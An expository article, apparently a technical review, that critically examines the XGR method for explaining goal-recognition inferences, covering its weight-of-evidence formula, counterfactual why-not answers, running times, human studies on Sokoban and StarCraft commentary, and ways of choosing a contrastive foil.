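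XGR cites the action after which the odds of the goal were highest. This is the last action if every action raises the odds, but it can be an earlier one. Suppose three actions add 1.5, 0.1 and −0.3 to the case for a goal. The running totals are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.3, so XGR cites the second action, even though it added only 0.1.

### Where the missing term went

The appendix to the 2024 paper shows how this came about. It starts with the correct relation, that the weight of evidence is the final log odds minus the initial log odds. If the goals are equally probable at the start, the initial odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. The appendix therefore drops the initial odds.

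That works for the first action, or for the whole walk treated as one piece of evidence. But the appendix then applies the shortened formula to an action that follows others. If c stands for the earlier actions, the full formula is:

woe(g/g′ : e | c) = log [P(g | e, c) / P(g′ | e, c)] − log [P(g | c) / P(g′ | c)]

The term after the minus sign is the log odds just before the new action. It can be nonzero even when the goals start out equally probable, because earlier actions may already have favoured one of them. Before the seventh move, for example, the odds of g2 against g1 were 5 to 3. The move raised them to 2 to 1, a factor of 1.2, and log 1.2 is 0.18. Without the subtraction, the result would be log 2, or 0.69.

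Good notes that the statistician Harold Jeffreys took this shortcut in his 1939 book by always assuming even starting odds, which reduced his weight of evidence to the logarithm of the final odds. The shortcut causes problems only when someone uses the result to compare successive pieces of evidence.

The shortcut also depends on the starting probabilities being equal. If g1 had started out twice as probable as g2, the odds of g2 against g1 after the fifth move would be 2 to 3, and the shortened formula would give −0.41, as if the move had counted against g2. The added evidence would still be 0.28. The appendix gives a version for unequal starting probabilities, which subtracts the starting odds. That would correct this error, but the result would still be a running total.

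### Which one does the user need?

XGR's sentence about the grid is a reasonable answer to the plain question "why g2?", which contrasts g2 with both g1 and g3. The fifth move is the best answer to "why g2 rather than g1?", but it helped g3 exactly as much as it helped g2. If g1 and g3 count as a single alternative, the published figures imply that the four moves added 0.13, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.17 to the case for g2. The eighth move added the most because it counts against both rivals. (On an open grid, the fifth would add slightly more than the eighth, 0.13 to 0.12.) XGR's formula did not select the eighth move for this reason, however.

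Total evidence is useful to someone who wants to know how strong the case for a goal has become. An officer deciding whether to send out a patrol boat should consider everything the vessel has done, and it doesn't much matter which manoeuvre contributed what. Totals also avoid the tendency of added evidence to give most of the credit to the earliest of several similar actions. The fifth, sixth and seventh moves would have been equally large detours for an agent heading for g1, but under Mirroring each added less evidence than the one before.

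Added evidence is more useful to someone who wants to know which action made the difference, or who doubts one of the observations. Suppose the officer suspects that the latest position report is wrong. A score of 0.85 beside that report suggests that the inference depends on it, but removing it would only reduce the score to 0.69. An answer of the form "because the agent did this" also suggests that this particular action mattered, so it should cite the whole walk if the score is for the whole walk.

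Later papers have interpreted the evidence both ways. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes XGR's evidence as partial trajectories, which matches what the formula computes. Da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), including XGR co-creator Mor Vered, consider observations singly in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*. They score each observation by how much it changed a goal's probability, with an optional discount for older observations. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) changed XGR to select evidence against a goal by the largest drop in its score, but it still selects evidence for the goal by the highest total.

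In one of da Silva Ferreira and colleagues' examples, a recogniser observes three planetary rovers and assigns probabilities to six possible missions. After ten observations, the two most likely missions have probabilities of 23.7% and 22.5%. The explanation cites the first observation, a rover's move between two waypoints, because it raised those probabilities by about 10 and 8 percentage points. Their method can also cite several observations whose contributions are similarly large, whereas XGR cites more than one only in a tie.

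Percentage points are easier to understand than log odds, but they are again open to Good's objection that equal changes in probability can represent very different amounts of evidence. They also measure support for one goal against all the others combined, so they cannot show which observation favoured it over a particular rival. Subtracting successive XGR scores would avoid both problems, using only information XGR already has.

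### What the explanation is faithful to

An explanation of an inference is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the conclusion. XGR's explanations are faithful to the recogniser's output in that they come from the probabilities it assigned, but they are not based on how it arrived at those probabilities.

This is why XGR can work with any recogniser that gives a probability for each goal. Alshehri and colleagues used it with Mirroring, but a language model could replace Mirroring. Gusmão and colleagues instructed their models to score every candidate goal between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. XGR could take such scores as input, although someone would have to run the model again after each action to get a full series. The explanation would then at least match the scores, unlike some of the reasons those models wrote themselves.

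The drawback is that XGR can't explain why an action changed the probabilities. One recogniser might lower the probability of g1 because a planner found that the agent had taken a detour, and another because it had memorised the usual routes. If both produced the same probabilities, XGR would give the same explanation for each. Some recognisers for self-driving cars allow explanations of their inner workings because they use decision trees or other structures that a person can inspect. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues point out that this may not be feasible in every domain.

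XGR's sentences also don't show how strong the evidence is, which depends heavily on the recogniser. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues taught their participants a rule of thumb: a weight below 1.15 is not worth mentioning, one between 2.3 and 4.61 is strong, and anything higher is decisive. By that standard, even the top score on the grid, 0.85, is not worth mentioning. If the recogniser had used Ramírez and Geffner's exponential rule with β at 1, the total after seven moves would have been above 5, which is decisive. XGR could give the same sentence in both cases, so a user would have to look at the probabilities to notice the difference.

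Those probabilities may be badly wrong. The neural classifier that Anschel and Keren tested on roundabout traffic often assigned a probability of at least 0.92 to a wrong exit. That leaves at most 0.08 for any other exit, so XGR's score for the wrong exit would be at least 2.4, which is in the strong range. XGR would correctly report which of the car's movements preceded the classifier's peak confidence, but its answer would not show the user that this confidence was misplaced.

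## How does it explain why it did not infer another goal?

Someone who asks "why not g1?" has already named the foil, g1. XGR's explanation gives an observed action that counts against g1, along with what the agent would have done at that point if it had been heading for g1.

### Finding the action

To answer "why not g1?", XGR uses the same lists of scores as for "why g2?". From the list for g2 against g1, it picks the action with the lowest score instead of the highest. Alshehri and colleagues call this action the counterfactual observational marker. If several actions tie for the lowest score, XGR cites them all.

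On the grid, the scores of g2 against g1 rise from 0.28 at the fifth move to 0.85 at the eighth, so the marker for g1 is the fifth move, from cell 23 right to cell 24. The list for g2 against g3 has only one score, 0.18 for the eighth move, so the marker for g3 is that move, from cell 26 up to cell 17.

To explain why the recogniser rejected g1, XGR cites the move with the lowest score, even though a low score means a weak case against g1. This works here because the scores are running totals and the list leaves out the early moves. XGR scores a pair of goals only when the recogniser predicts one and rejects the other, which doesn't happen during the first four moves, when all three goals are tied. The first score on the list therefore belongs to the move that put g1 behind, and it is also the lowest because the total grows as the agent walks on. If the list included the first four moves,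 each with a score of zero, XGR would cite all four as reasons against g1, although they fit g1 perfectly.

In their 2025 paper, Alshehri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on the list containing only positive scores. Their newer version compares each goal with all the others together, so a score can be negative. One of their examples is a car that drives straight on for two observations and then turns right, away from a park. The park's score falls to −0.33 at the turn, then to −0.56, −0.67 and −0.76 as the car drives on. The lowest score belongs to the last observation, well after the turn. They therefore look for the largest drop instead, which picks out the turn. (As printed, their formula credits each drop to the observation before it, but their worked examples credit the right one.)

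### Working out what the agent would have done

XGR then goes back to the state just before the marker and uses a planner to find a route from there to the rejected goal. It reports the first action of that route, called the counterfactual action. If the marker is the action at step t, the planner solves the problem ⟨Ξ, sₜ₋₁, g′⟩, where Ξ is the domain model, sₜ₋₁ is the state before the marker and g′ is the rejected goal.

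| Question | What the agent did | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Why not g1? | Moved right, from cell 23 to 24 | Moved up, from cell 23 to 14 |
| Why not g3? | Moved up, from cell 26 to 17 | Moved right, from cell 26 to 27 |

Alshehri and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that the marker alone is not very useful for understanding why the system rejected a goal. A user who hears only that the agent moved right from cell 23 has to remember where g1 is and work out what the agent should have done instead. Including the counterfactual action spares the user from having to work this out. It also puts the answer in the form Miller asked for, a pair of values for the same variable, which at cell 23 is ⟨right, up⟩.

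The counterfactual action also helps the user check the inference. Suppose a recogniser rules out a port as a vessel's destination because the vessel sailed past the channel that leads to it. If the explanation is that a vessel bound for the port would have turned into the channel, an officer who knows that the channel was closed that day can see that the inference is unsound. The marker alone, a position report from near the channel, would be much less likely to remind the officer of the closure.

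### Two answers to one contrast

If g2 is the fact and g1 is the foil, "why g2?" and "why not g1?" are about the same contrast. Yet XGR answers "why g2?" with the eighth move and "why not g1?" with the fifth.

Some of this difference is legitimate, because the plain question also covers g3. But if g3 had never been a candidate, the two questions would be the same. The odds of g2 against g1 would not change, so XGR would have the same list of four scores. It would still cite the eighth move for one question and the fifth for the other, because it picks from opposite ends of the list.

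The same thing happens when Alshehri and colleagues use XGR to rank a player's moves for each question in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to storage locations. Apart from one tie, the why-not ranking is the reverse of the why ranking. The top answer to "why?" is the eighth and last move, and the top answer to "why not?" is the second move, the earliest that XGR could score. When the evidence keeps growing, XGR explains the inferred goal by the latest move and the rejected goal by the earliest move that counted against it.

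For the grid, the why-not answer is the better of the two, because it cites the move that added the most evidence for g2 over g1. The way people ask questions is another reason to cite an early move. Winikoff argues that someone who asks "why X and not F?" is indicating that X was the earliest action they did not expect. He is discussing questions about an agent's actions rather than its goals, but his point suggests that people look for the place where things first went differently.

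When g3 is the foil, the list has only one entry, so that entry has both the highest and the lowest score. XGR therefore gives the move up from cell 26 as both the reason for g2 and the reason against g3. This is expected with a single contrast, and it means the two answers differ only in the counterfactual action.

### When XGR picks the wrong action

The earliest action on the list may be less important than a later one. Suppose a vessel could be heading for port A or port B, and the scores for B over A after three observations are 0.05, 0.10 and 1.90. The first observation might be a slight drift that a current could have caused, and the third a sharp turn towards B. If the officer asks "why not A?", XGR selects the drift as the explanation, while the largest-change rule from the 2025 paper would select the turn.

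Unequal starting probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose g2 had started out twice as probable as either of the other goals. The recogniser would reject g1 from the beginning, and the list for g2 against g1 would include the first four moves. Those moves don't affect the odds, so they would tie for the lowest score, and XGR would cite all of them as reasons against g1. The real reason at that stage would be the starting probabilities. The appendix to the 2024 paper gives a version of the formula for unequal starting probabilities, but it doesn't fix this, because it gives the four moves a score of zero, which is still the lowest on the list.

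An agent that changes its mind can produce a stranger result. If the grid has no walls, the published figures put g1 in cell 5, two cells above cell 23, g2 in cell 8, two cells above cell 26, and g3 in cell 45, the bottom right corner. Suppose the agent reaches cell 26 on its seventh move, then turns round and walks back to cell 23. Under Mirroring, g3 is now narrowly ahead of g2, and g1 is still last. The scores of g3 against g1 from the fifth move onwards are:

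0.28, 0.51, 0.69, 0.51, 0.36, 0.22

The last step, from cell 24 back to cell 23, has the lowest score, so XGR would use it as the reason against g1. Yet this step took the agent towards g1 and made g1 more probable. To find the counterfactual action, XGR would plan a route from cell 24 to cell 5, and one of the shortest routes begins with a step left. XGR's explanation could therefore be that the goal is not g1 because the agent moved left from cell 24, and that the agent would have moved left from there if the goal had been g1.

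A rule based on added evidence would avoid all three mistakes. It would give the drift little weight, ignore the four uninformative moves and count the step back in favour of g1.

### When the counterfactual action misleads

Even when XGR picks the right marker, the counterfactual action can mislead. In an example from the 2024 paper, an agent heading for g3 would have moved right from cell 26 to cell 27, but that move is also part of a slower route to g2 (right to 27, up to 18, up to 9, then left). XGR reports the first action towards the rejected goal without checking whether that action also belongs to a plan for the inferred one.

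The case is less serious than it looks, because the slower route to g2 is two steps longer than the best one. If the agent had moved right at cell 26, Mirroring would have given g3 a probability of about 45% and g2 about 36% (assuming no walls), so the counterfactual action would have changed the conclusion to g3.

The answer about g1 has a bigger problem, which the paper does not mention. A move up at cell 23 would only have left g1 tied with g2. The 2023 paper describes the counterfactual action as what should have happened for the other goal to be the predicted one, which is false for g1 on an open grid. XGR's actual sentence describes only what the agent would have done if its goal had been g1, but a user could easily take it to mean that a move up would have led the system to infer g1.

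*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) sets a stricter standard. Its method is for robots whose decisions follow a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions. To answer "why A and not B?", the method pairs every reason for A with at least one counterfactual, and each counterfactual must be enough to bring about B. Moving up at cell 23 would fail that test for g1. XGR could apply a similar test by rerunning the recogniser on the altered walk, then show the user whether the counterfactual action would have changed the conclusion.

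Another difficulty is that a planner normally returns one plan, even if several are equally good. On an open grid, an agent heading from cell 26 to g3 in the bottom right corner could just as well go down as right. XGR reports that the agent would have gone right, but the plan shows only that it could have. This matters more in domains where the agent can do things in any order. In the rover missions that da Silva Ferreira and colleagues used, each mission has five requirements, such as sending soil data from a particular place, and three rovers share the work. The first action of a plan may then depend more on how the planner breaks ties than on the mission. Saying "could have" would be more accurate, or XGR could list every action that begins a best plan, though this would require more planning.

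Saying what the agent "would" have done also assumes that the agent is efficient. A captain heading for port A might take a longer route to avoid rough water, but XGR's explanation would still be that a vessel bound for A would have taken the direct course. The planner uses only the action costs in the domain model, so if the model leaves out the weather, the counterfactual action is what an ideal captain would do, not necessarily what this one would do. XGR also cannot always produce a score, because the calculation requires dividing by zero if the recogniser gives a goal a probability of zero. This can happen in Sokoban, where a player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push against a wall can make a goal permanently unreachable.

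Missing observations affect both parts of the answer. The 2024 paper assumes a complete sequence of observations and leaves gaps for future work, and the 2023 paper does the same for noisy observations. Suppose the recogniser misses the fifth move on the grid and next sees the agent going from cell 24 to cell 25. Even if it can fill in the missing step, the list begins with the sixth move, at 0.51. XGR cites that move and plans from cell 24, which an agent taking a shortest route to g1 would never have entered. The answer is still roughly right because the gap is only one step long. A vessel that switches off its tracking signal may leave a gap of many miles, which may include the turn that mattered.

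### How long it takes

Alshehri and colleagues measured XGR's running time on eight benchmark domains, with Mirroring as the recogniser. The times are averages per problem.

| Domain | Mirroring and XGR together (seconds) | XGR alone (seconds) | Increase in running time | Planning as a share of XGR's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.14 | 0.014 | 11% | 74% |
| Campus | 0.21 | 0.019 | 10% | 87% |
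| Intrusion | 0.69 | 0.215 | 45% | 70% |
| Satellite | 16.76 | 1.794 | 12% | 99% |
| Ferry | 71.22 | 6.276 | 10% | 99.7% |
| Miconic | 109.12 | 1.636 | 1.5% | 98.7% |
| Rovers | 135.23 | 3.710 | 2.8% | 99.6% |
| Zeno-Travel | 221.77 | 8.856 | 4.2% | 99.7% |

They summarize the increase as between 0.2% and 45%, although the smallest increase in their results is 1.5%. They attribute 70% to 99% of XGR's time to planning. The 45% increase amounts to only about a fifth of a second. In Zeno-Travel, the explanation takes almost nine seconds on average, after an inference that takes more than three minutes. The standard deviation of the explanation time there is nearly twelve seconds, so some explanations must have taken much longer than nine.

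Alshehri and colleagues suggest using faster planners, such as ones built for a particular domain. Mirroring may allow a simpler solution, because it has already planned these routes. For instance, when the agent reached cell 23, Mirroring planned a route from there to g1. The first action of that route is the counterfactual action that XGR later calls the planner to find. Saving those plans would avoid most of the extra planning, except where Vered and Kaminka's shortcuts had skipped a planner call.

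A recogniser that doesn't use a planner, such as a language model, has no such plans to save. Someone would have to supply a domain model and a planner to produce why-not answers. If the recogniser takes a fraction of a second, the planning could take longer than the inference. The counterfactual action would also come from a program that had no part in the inference. A network trained on real voyages might have rejected port A because vessels bound for A usually keep close to the coast, while the planner, which uses only distances, gives heading straight out to sea as the counterfactual action.

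## Are these the reasons people would give?

Alshehri and colleagues designed XGR to explain an inferred goal with the kind of evidence people cite. To identify that evidence, they collected explanations from people watching a puzzle game and from commentators on professional video-game matches. They later compared XGR's answers with the choices of three annotators. The results give decent support for citing one informative action and weaker support for XGR's way of choosing it.

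### Malle's account of explaining behaviour

To sort the explanations, Alshehri and colleagues started from the work of Bertram Malle, a psychologist who studies how people explain behaviour in everyday life. In Malle's account, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, such as a habit or a physical event. They usually explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons, the beliefs, desires and values that made the action seem sensible to the agent. For instance, they might say that a captain turns towards port because she wants shelter and believes a storm is coming. Sometimes they instead cite the background to those reasons, such as the captain's upbringing, or whatever enabled her to succeed, such as a following wind.

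Alshehri and colleagues used only the part of Malle's account about reasons, and they had to adapt it. Malle's account explains an action by the agent's goal, whereas in goal recognition the action is known and people have to explain why they believe the agent has a particular goal. The observer's beliefs therefore matter most, including what the observer has just seen the agent do. The observational marker, the action used in XGR to answer "why?", comes from these beliefs.

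### What people said about Sokoban

Alshehri and colleagues recruited 36 people online to watch 18 short clips of Sokoban. Each clip stopped when the player had carried out between 25% and 83% of a plan. In some clips the player took detours or got stuck, so participants also had to make sense of inefficient behaviour. The participants rated how likely each goal was and then explained their ratings. Twelve explained why they had rated a goal as the most likely, twelve why they had not rated the other goals as the most likely, and twelve did both. After discarding very short or meaningless answers, the researchers had 828 explanations.

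They labelled the content of these explanations with a set of codes, which numbered 17 after they added the StarCraft material. Four of the researchers independently coded a tenth of the data and agreed about 75% of the time. Two of them then coded the rest.

People often picked out a single action as the key to the sequence. One participant noted that the player had "positioned itself on top of the box" and concluded that it would push the box down to goal 2. Alshehri and colleagues call this key action, the observational marker, the predominant concept in the explanations. That is a bit strong, because it was only the fourth most common code. Objects and their positions came up more often, but it is hard to say anything about Sokoban without mentioning them. The third most common code, plans (what the player was going to do next), is stronger evidence against the claim.

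The remark about the box contains both a marker and a plan, and the plan connects the player's position to goal 2. XGR's answer to "why?" would give only the position, just as its answer on the grid leaves the user to work out that the last move leads to g2. XGR could add this connection using the routes that Mirroring has already planned.

People's explanations were also longer than XGR's. They averaged about 23 words when people had to explain only why, compared with 12 in XGR's sentence about the grid, though a bonus for thoughtful answers may have contributed to the difference. Unlike XGR, people also used phrases such as "I suspect" to show how sure they were, and when the player's moves made little sense for any goal, they tended to say what would happen if the player carried on, for example that a box would become impossible to deliver.

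Participants also cited evidence against a rejected goal, mostly when asked why they had not chosen it. XGR uses this kind of evidence, called the counterfactual observational marker, to answer "why not?" questions.

### What StarCraft commentators said

The other study used live commentary on StarCraft, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight for territory. Each player sees only part of the map, and both act at once. The commentary came from a collection by Penney, Dodge and colleagues in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*. The collection covers ten professional games from 2016 and 2017, each with two commentators. Alshehri and colleagues sampled 300 passages and kept the 132 in which a commentator predicted what a player was trying to do.

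The commentators also relied heavily on observational markers, which is evidence that the habit is not limited to puzzle games or amateurs. But the coders found no counterfactual observational markers in this sample. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that this is because the commentators were short of time and had a knowledgeable audience.

A simpler explanation is that nobody had asked the commentators why a player hadn't done something. Penney and colleagues had already sorted the 1,024 explanatory remarks in their collection by the question each implicitly answered, and only six answered a question of this kind. Commentators can evidently cite evidence against a rejected goal, but they rarely have occasion to. In one of the six remarks, the commentator knew that a certain early attack wasn't coming because a worker unit had left some time ago.

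The two teams' findings also differ on how often commentators explain why. Penney and colleagues found such explanations in only 27 of 1,024 remarks, while Alshehri and colleagues report that "why?" was the question their commentators answered most often. This is partly because Alshehri and colleagues kept only the predictions. The teams also probably used different definitions, since Penney and colleagues were looking for reasons for a player's action, and Alshehri and colleagues for reasons for a commentator's prediction. The second definition is the relevant one for goal recognition, but 132 selected passages can't show how often people give such reasons unprompted.

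### Asking both questions

Alshehri and colleagues also sorted the Sokoban answers by which goals they gave causes for. On the grid, the three types might look like this:

| Type of answer | Gives causes for | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | The inferred goal only | It turned up at cell 26, towards g2. |
| Explicit | The rejected goal only | It walked past cell 23, where it would have turned up for g1. |
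| Extensive | Both | It walked past the turn for g1 and went up at cell 26, towards g2. |

The answers to the two questions differed more when the same people answered both. Compared with people who were asked only one of the questions, they gave implicit answers to "why?" more often and explicit answers to "why not?" more often.

This makes sense if people treat the pair of answers as one explanation. They don't need to mention the rejected goals under "why?" if they will cover them under "why not?", but when they get only one question, any contrast has to go in that answer. XGR therefore splits its explanation in a way similar to people who are asked both questions. It fits less well when a user asks only "why g2?", because XGR still gives the same implicit answer, while a person would be more likely to mention g1 or g3.

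The evidence for this is weak. Each group had twelve people, and Alshehri and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference. They also give the order of the questions inconsistently, first saying that participants answered "why?" before "why not?" and later saying the reverse. The order may not matter much, since after the first clip everyone in that group knew both questions were coming.

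### Three annotators and fifteen puzzles

These studies showed what kinds of things people mention. To test whether XGR picks the same actions as people, Alshehri and colleagues (2023) asked three graduate students to annotate 15 new Sokoban scenarios. The students watched a partial game and saw which goals Mirroring had predicted and rejected. For each question, they marked the most important action and, if they wished, a second one. They also proposed a counterfactual action. The researchers combined the students' choices into a single standard by majority vote, though they reported that the three never disagreed.

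The game had three versions, with five scenarios each. The table gives the number of scenarios in which XGR fully agreed with the annotators.

| Version of the game | Why? | Why not? | Counterfactual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Two boxes, pushed one at a time | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Two boxes, which the player can push together | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
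| Total | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

This is much better than chance, since each scenario has several actions to choose from. XGR did best on "why not?" questions, where its answer is usually the earliest action that counts against the rejected goal. People apparently look for the same thing.

XGR's counterfactual actions matched the annotators' in every game with one box. All four mismatches came from games with two boxes, three of them from the version in which the player has to push the boxes separately. A player with two deliveries to make can often start with either, and XGR reports only one of the possible first moves. In some of these mismatches, XGR and the annotators may therefore have given different but equally sensible moves.

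The test used only fifteen scenarios from one game, and its format favoured XGR. Annotators could only mark actions, so they could not mention a plan or express doubt, which people had done when they could write freely. The test also did not compare XGR with a simple rule. When the evidence for a goal keeps growing, XGR's answer to "why?" is the last action, so a program that always cited the last action might have matched the annotators' answers nearly as often.

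### One action, two questions

Alshehri and colleagues attribute all four disagreements over "why?" to the annotators, so these cases deserve a closer look. They describe one in detail, the eight-move game in which XGR's rankings for the two questions ran in opposite directions. Mirroring has inferred which of three candidate pairs of locations two boxes are going to. The player has to stand to the right of the boxes to push them both to the predicted pair, and to the left to push them to either of the other pairs.

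XGR's answer to "why?" was the eighth move, which was part of getting into position on the right. The annotators instead chose the second and seventh moves. For "why not?", their answer matched XGR's. It was the second move, which took the player away from both rejected pairs. The annotators therefore used the second move to answer both questions, and they also used one action for both in other scenarios where their answers differed from XGR's.

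XGR put the second move at the bottom of its ranking for "why?", but the published error for this scenario is a moderate 0.44, where 0 is full agreement. That figure is consistent with averaging two gaps, six places for the second move and one place for the seventh, and dividing by the eight observations. The seventh move, which XGR ranked second, therefore lowers the average and makes much of the disagreement about the second move hard to see.

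The annotators had good reason to answer the two questions alike, because the list had three candidates and an action that counts against two of them supports the third. Alshehri and colleagues suggest instead that the annotators confused the questions or simply preferred to give the same answer to both. The second move may also have added most of the evidence, with the later moves adding little. If so, the annotators were judging each move by the evidence it added, while XGR used the running total. This can't be checked from the published rankings, which give the order of the moves but not their scores.

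In a follow-up, the researchers showed the annotators two sets of explanations for each scenario in which they had seemed confused. One set came from XGR and the other from the annotators' own earlier choices. All three annotators preferred XGR's.

This result supports XGR less than it seems to. The same three people reconsidered only the scenarios in which they had disagreed with XGR, and nobody asked whether they would also change their minds about those in which they had agreed with it. XGR's set also cited different actions for the two questions, which may have looked more informative than citing the same action twice. And if the annotators' first choices are unreliable enough to overrule in four scenarios, they are a doubtful standard for the other eleven. The follow-up does suggest that the explanation a person comes up with isn't always the one they would most like to receive.

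### Which questions do people ask?

Alshehri and colleagues chose "why?" and "why not?" partly because users demand these explanations most. The evidence comes from a 2009 study in which Brian Lim and Anind Dey asked what people wanted to know about context-aware software, which responds to circumstances such as the date or the user's schedule. "Why?" and "why not?" were the most common requests. (Alshehri and colleagues cite a companion experiment by Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami, which tested the effects of explanations.)

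Although "why" was the most common question, only about 48 of 250 participants, or 19%, wanted to know why, according to Penney and colleagues. The demand may also depend on the kind of system. Penney and colleagues cite a study of smart homes in which users mainly wanted to know what was happening and had little interest in other questions. A resident of such a home might care more about which goal a recogniser had inferred than about why the recogniser inferred it.

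Penney and colleagues contrast the 19% with the commentators' remarks, of which fewer than 3% explained why a player had acted. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of people and the other a share of remarks, but the commentators clearly spent most of their time on other things, and more than half of their remarks described what was happening. Penney and colleagues point out that explaining why means connecting the present to something earlier, and commentators have to do this while the game continues.

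*Wait, But Why?* (Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2021) tested whether viewers of live games are better off without the reasons for what happens. The researchers showed 111 players of the strategy game Dota 2 ten minutes of a match with commentary. One group saw only the broadcast. Another could also click on a map to read short summaries of 12 events, and a third could read explanations of why those events had happened, based on comments from expert players. Compared with the broadcast-only group, the group with summaries remembered more about the match, and the group with reasons reported more mental effort.

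Robertson and colleagues conclude that viewers benefit from explanations but can't take in the reasons at the speed of the game. The memory test somewhat favored the summaries, which repeated what the commentators had said, and it tested recall of events, so it did not show who understood the players better. Commentators may leave out reasons because the game moves quickly, even if those reasons would be valuable to someone with more time. For example, an officer may have an hour to decide whether to intercept a vessel, while a viewer has only a few seconds before the next battle.

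## Which alternative should the explanation contrast with?

A contrastive explanation needs a foil, and users often don't name one. On the grid, the fifth move explains why the system inferred g2 rather than g1, and the eighth explains why it inferred g2 rather than g3. A user who suspected g1 but hears only about the eighth move doesn't learn why the system didn't infer g1. They may even conclude that the system ignored the fifth move.

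### How people work out an unstated foil

People have the same problem in conversation. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people 15 short stories with three alternatives to each outcome. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and Sally opens a window. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose the alternative the questioner probably had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next (before learning what Sally did), which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

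Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted the chosen foil, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. Before learning what Sally did, a reader might expect Frank to act. Afterwards, the likely foil is Sally turning on the air conditioning, which would have worked better.

This suggests that a recogniser should contrast its answer with the goal the user would now consider the most likely alternative, after seeing the agent's actions and hearing the answer, rather than the goal they expected at the start. But the participants were told to assume that the questioner knew what they knew. A recogniser can't assume this about its user. For example, an officer may have missed half of a vessel's voyage.

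Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B chose the most popular human foil in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two small models chose it in 6 and 5, and guessing would give 5. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why-questions. Newer models may be better at choosing the foil, but even the human participants often disagreed with one another.

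### Ways to choose a foil

The simplest method is to ask the user. This adds a step, and some users will have no particular alternative in mind. Others may name a goal that is not on the recogniser's list, though that would be worth finding out.

XGR can instead give one answer for each rejected goal. This covers the user's foil if it is on the list. On the grid this takes only two answers, but with 20 candidate goals it could take 19, most of them about goals the user never considered. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wanted explanations both to account for every rejected alternative and to leave out minor facts, and here those two requirements conflict.

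Another option is to treat all the rivals as a single foil, "not g2". This gives one short answer, but there may be no single reason that works against every rival. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

The system could also pick the closest rival. For classifiers, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, always used the second most likely class as the foil. They admit that this may not be the contrast the user wants, and suggest asking the user or learning from feedback. On the grid, the closest rival after eight moves is g3, which is a reasonable choice because the system came nearest to choosing it instead. But a contrast with g3 doesn't help someone who suspects g1. Picking the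 closest rival also fails after the seventh move, when g2 and g3 are tied and there is no reason to give for choosing one over the other.

Finally, the system can combine the answers for all the possible foils, as Winikoff does for agents that explain their own actions. On the grid, the combined answer would cite both the fifth move and the eighth. It would include what the user wants to know, but the user would have to find it. With many goals, the answer could become as long as the full plain explanation. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) derives unstated foils from the structure of the argument.

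### One rival or all of them

Treating all the rival goals as one foil also changes how much weight each move carries as evidence. The table shows how much evidence each move added for g2, calculated from Alshehri and colleagues' published probabilities.

| Move | Against g1 | Against g3 | Against g1 and g3 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (right, 23 to 24) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 6 (right, 24 to 25) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.09 |
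| 7 (right, 25 to 26) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 8 (up, 26 to 17) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The combined weight depends on how probable the move is if the goal is either g1 or g3. This probability is an average of the move's probabilities under the two goals, and the more probable goal counts for more. Before the fifth move, g1 and g3 are equally probable, so the combined weight is roughly halfway between 0.28 and 0. By the seventh move, g1 has become less probable than g3, so evidence against g1 counts for less, and the combined weight is about a third of the weight against g1.

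This is a drawback if the user still believes in g1. The average weights each rival goal by the probability the recogniser assigns to it, so evidence against an improbable goal counts for little, even though the user may think that goal is the most likely.

The total of 0.46 also doesn't show that the case against g1 is fairly clear while the case against g3 is weak. After all eight moves, g2 has a probability of only about 44%, so the agent is more likely to be heading for one of the other two goals than for g2. "Why g2 rather than g1?" and "why g2 rather than g3?" both make sense at this point, but "why g2 rather than not g2?" wrongly assumes that g2 is more likely than not.

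### Predicting what the user would have chosen

None of these methods, except asking the user, uses information about the user. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, instead predict which option a person would probably choose and use that as the foil. They tested this on a task unrelated to goal recognition, in which people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character.

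One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The system produces its explanation in four steps:

1. An AI model chooses an exercise for Natalie, which is the fact. It chooses pilates.
2. A second model predicts what an ordinary person would choose, which is the foil. It predicts resistance training.
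3. A contrast module works out where the two exercises differ.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into a short text.

The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The plain explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call "unilateral", justifies pilates by Natalie's fitness level, both her goals and her preferences, without mentioning any other exercise.

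Both models score an exercise by how well it fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences, but they weight these considerations differently. The AI model's weights come from an exercise expert, who compared pairs of exercises for 12 characters. The human model's weights come from 100 choices made by 20 people online. For each consideration k, the contrast module then calculates:

difference on k = AI's weight for k × (fit of the fact on k − fit of the foil on k)

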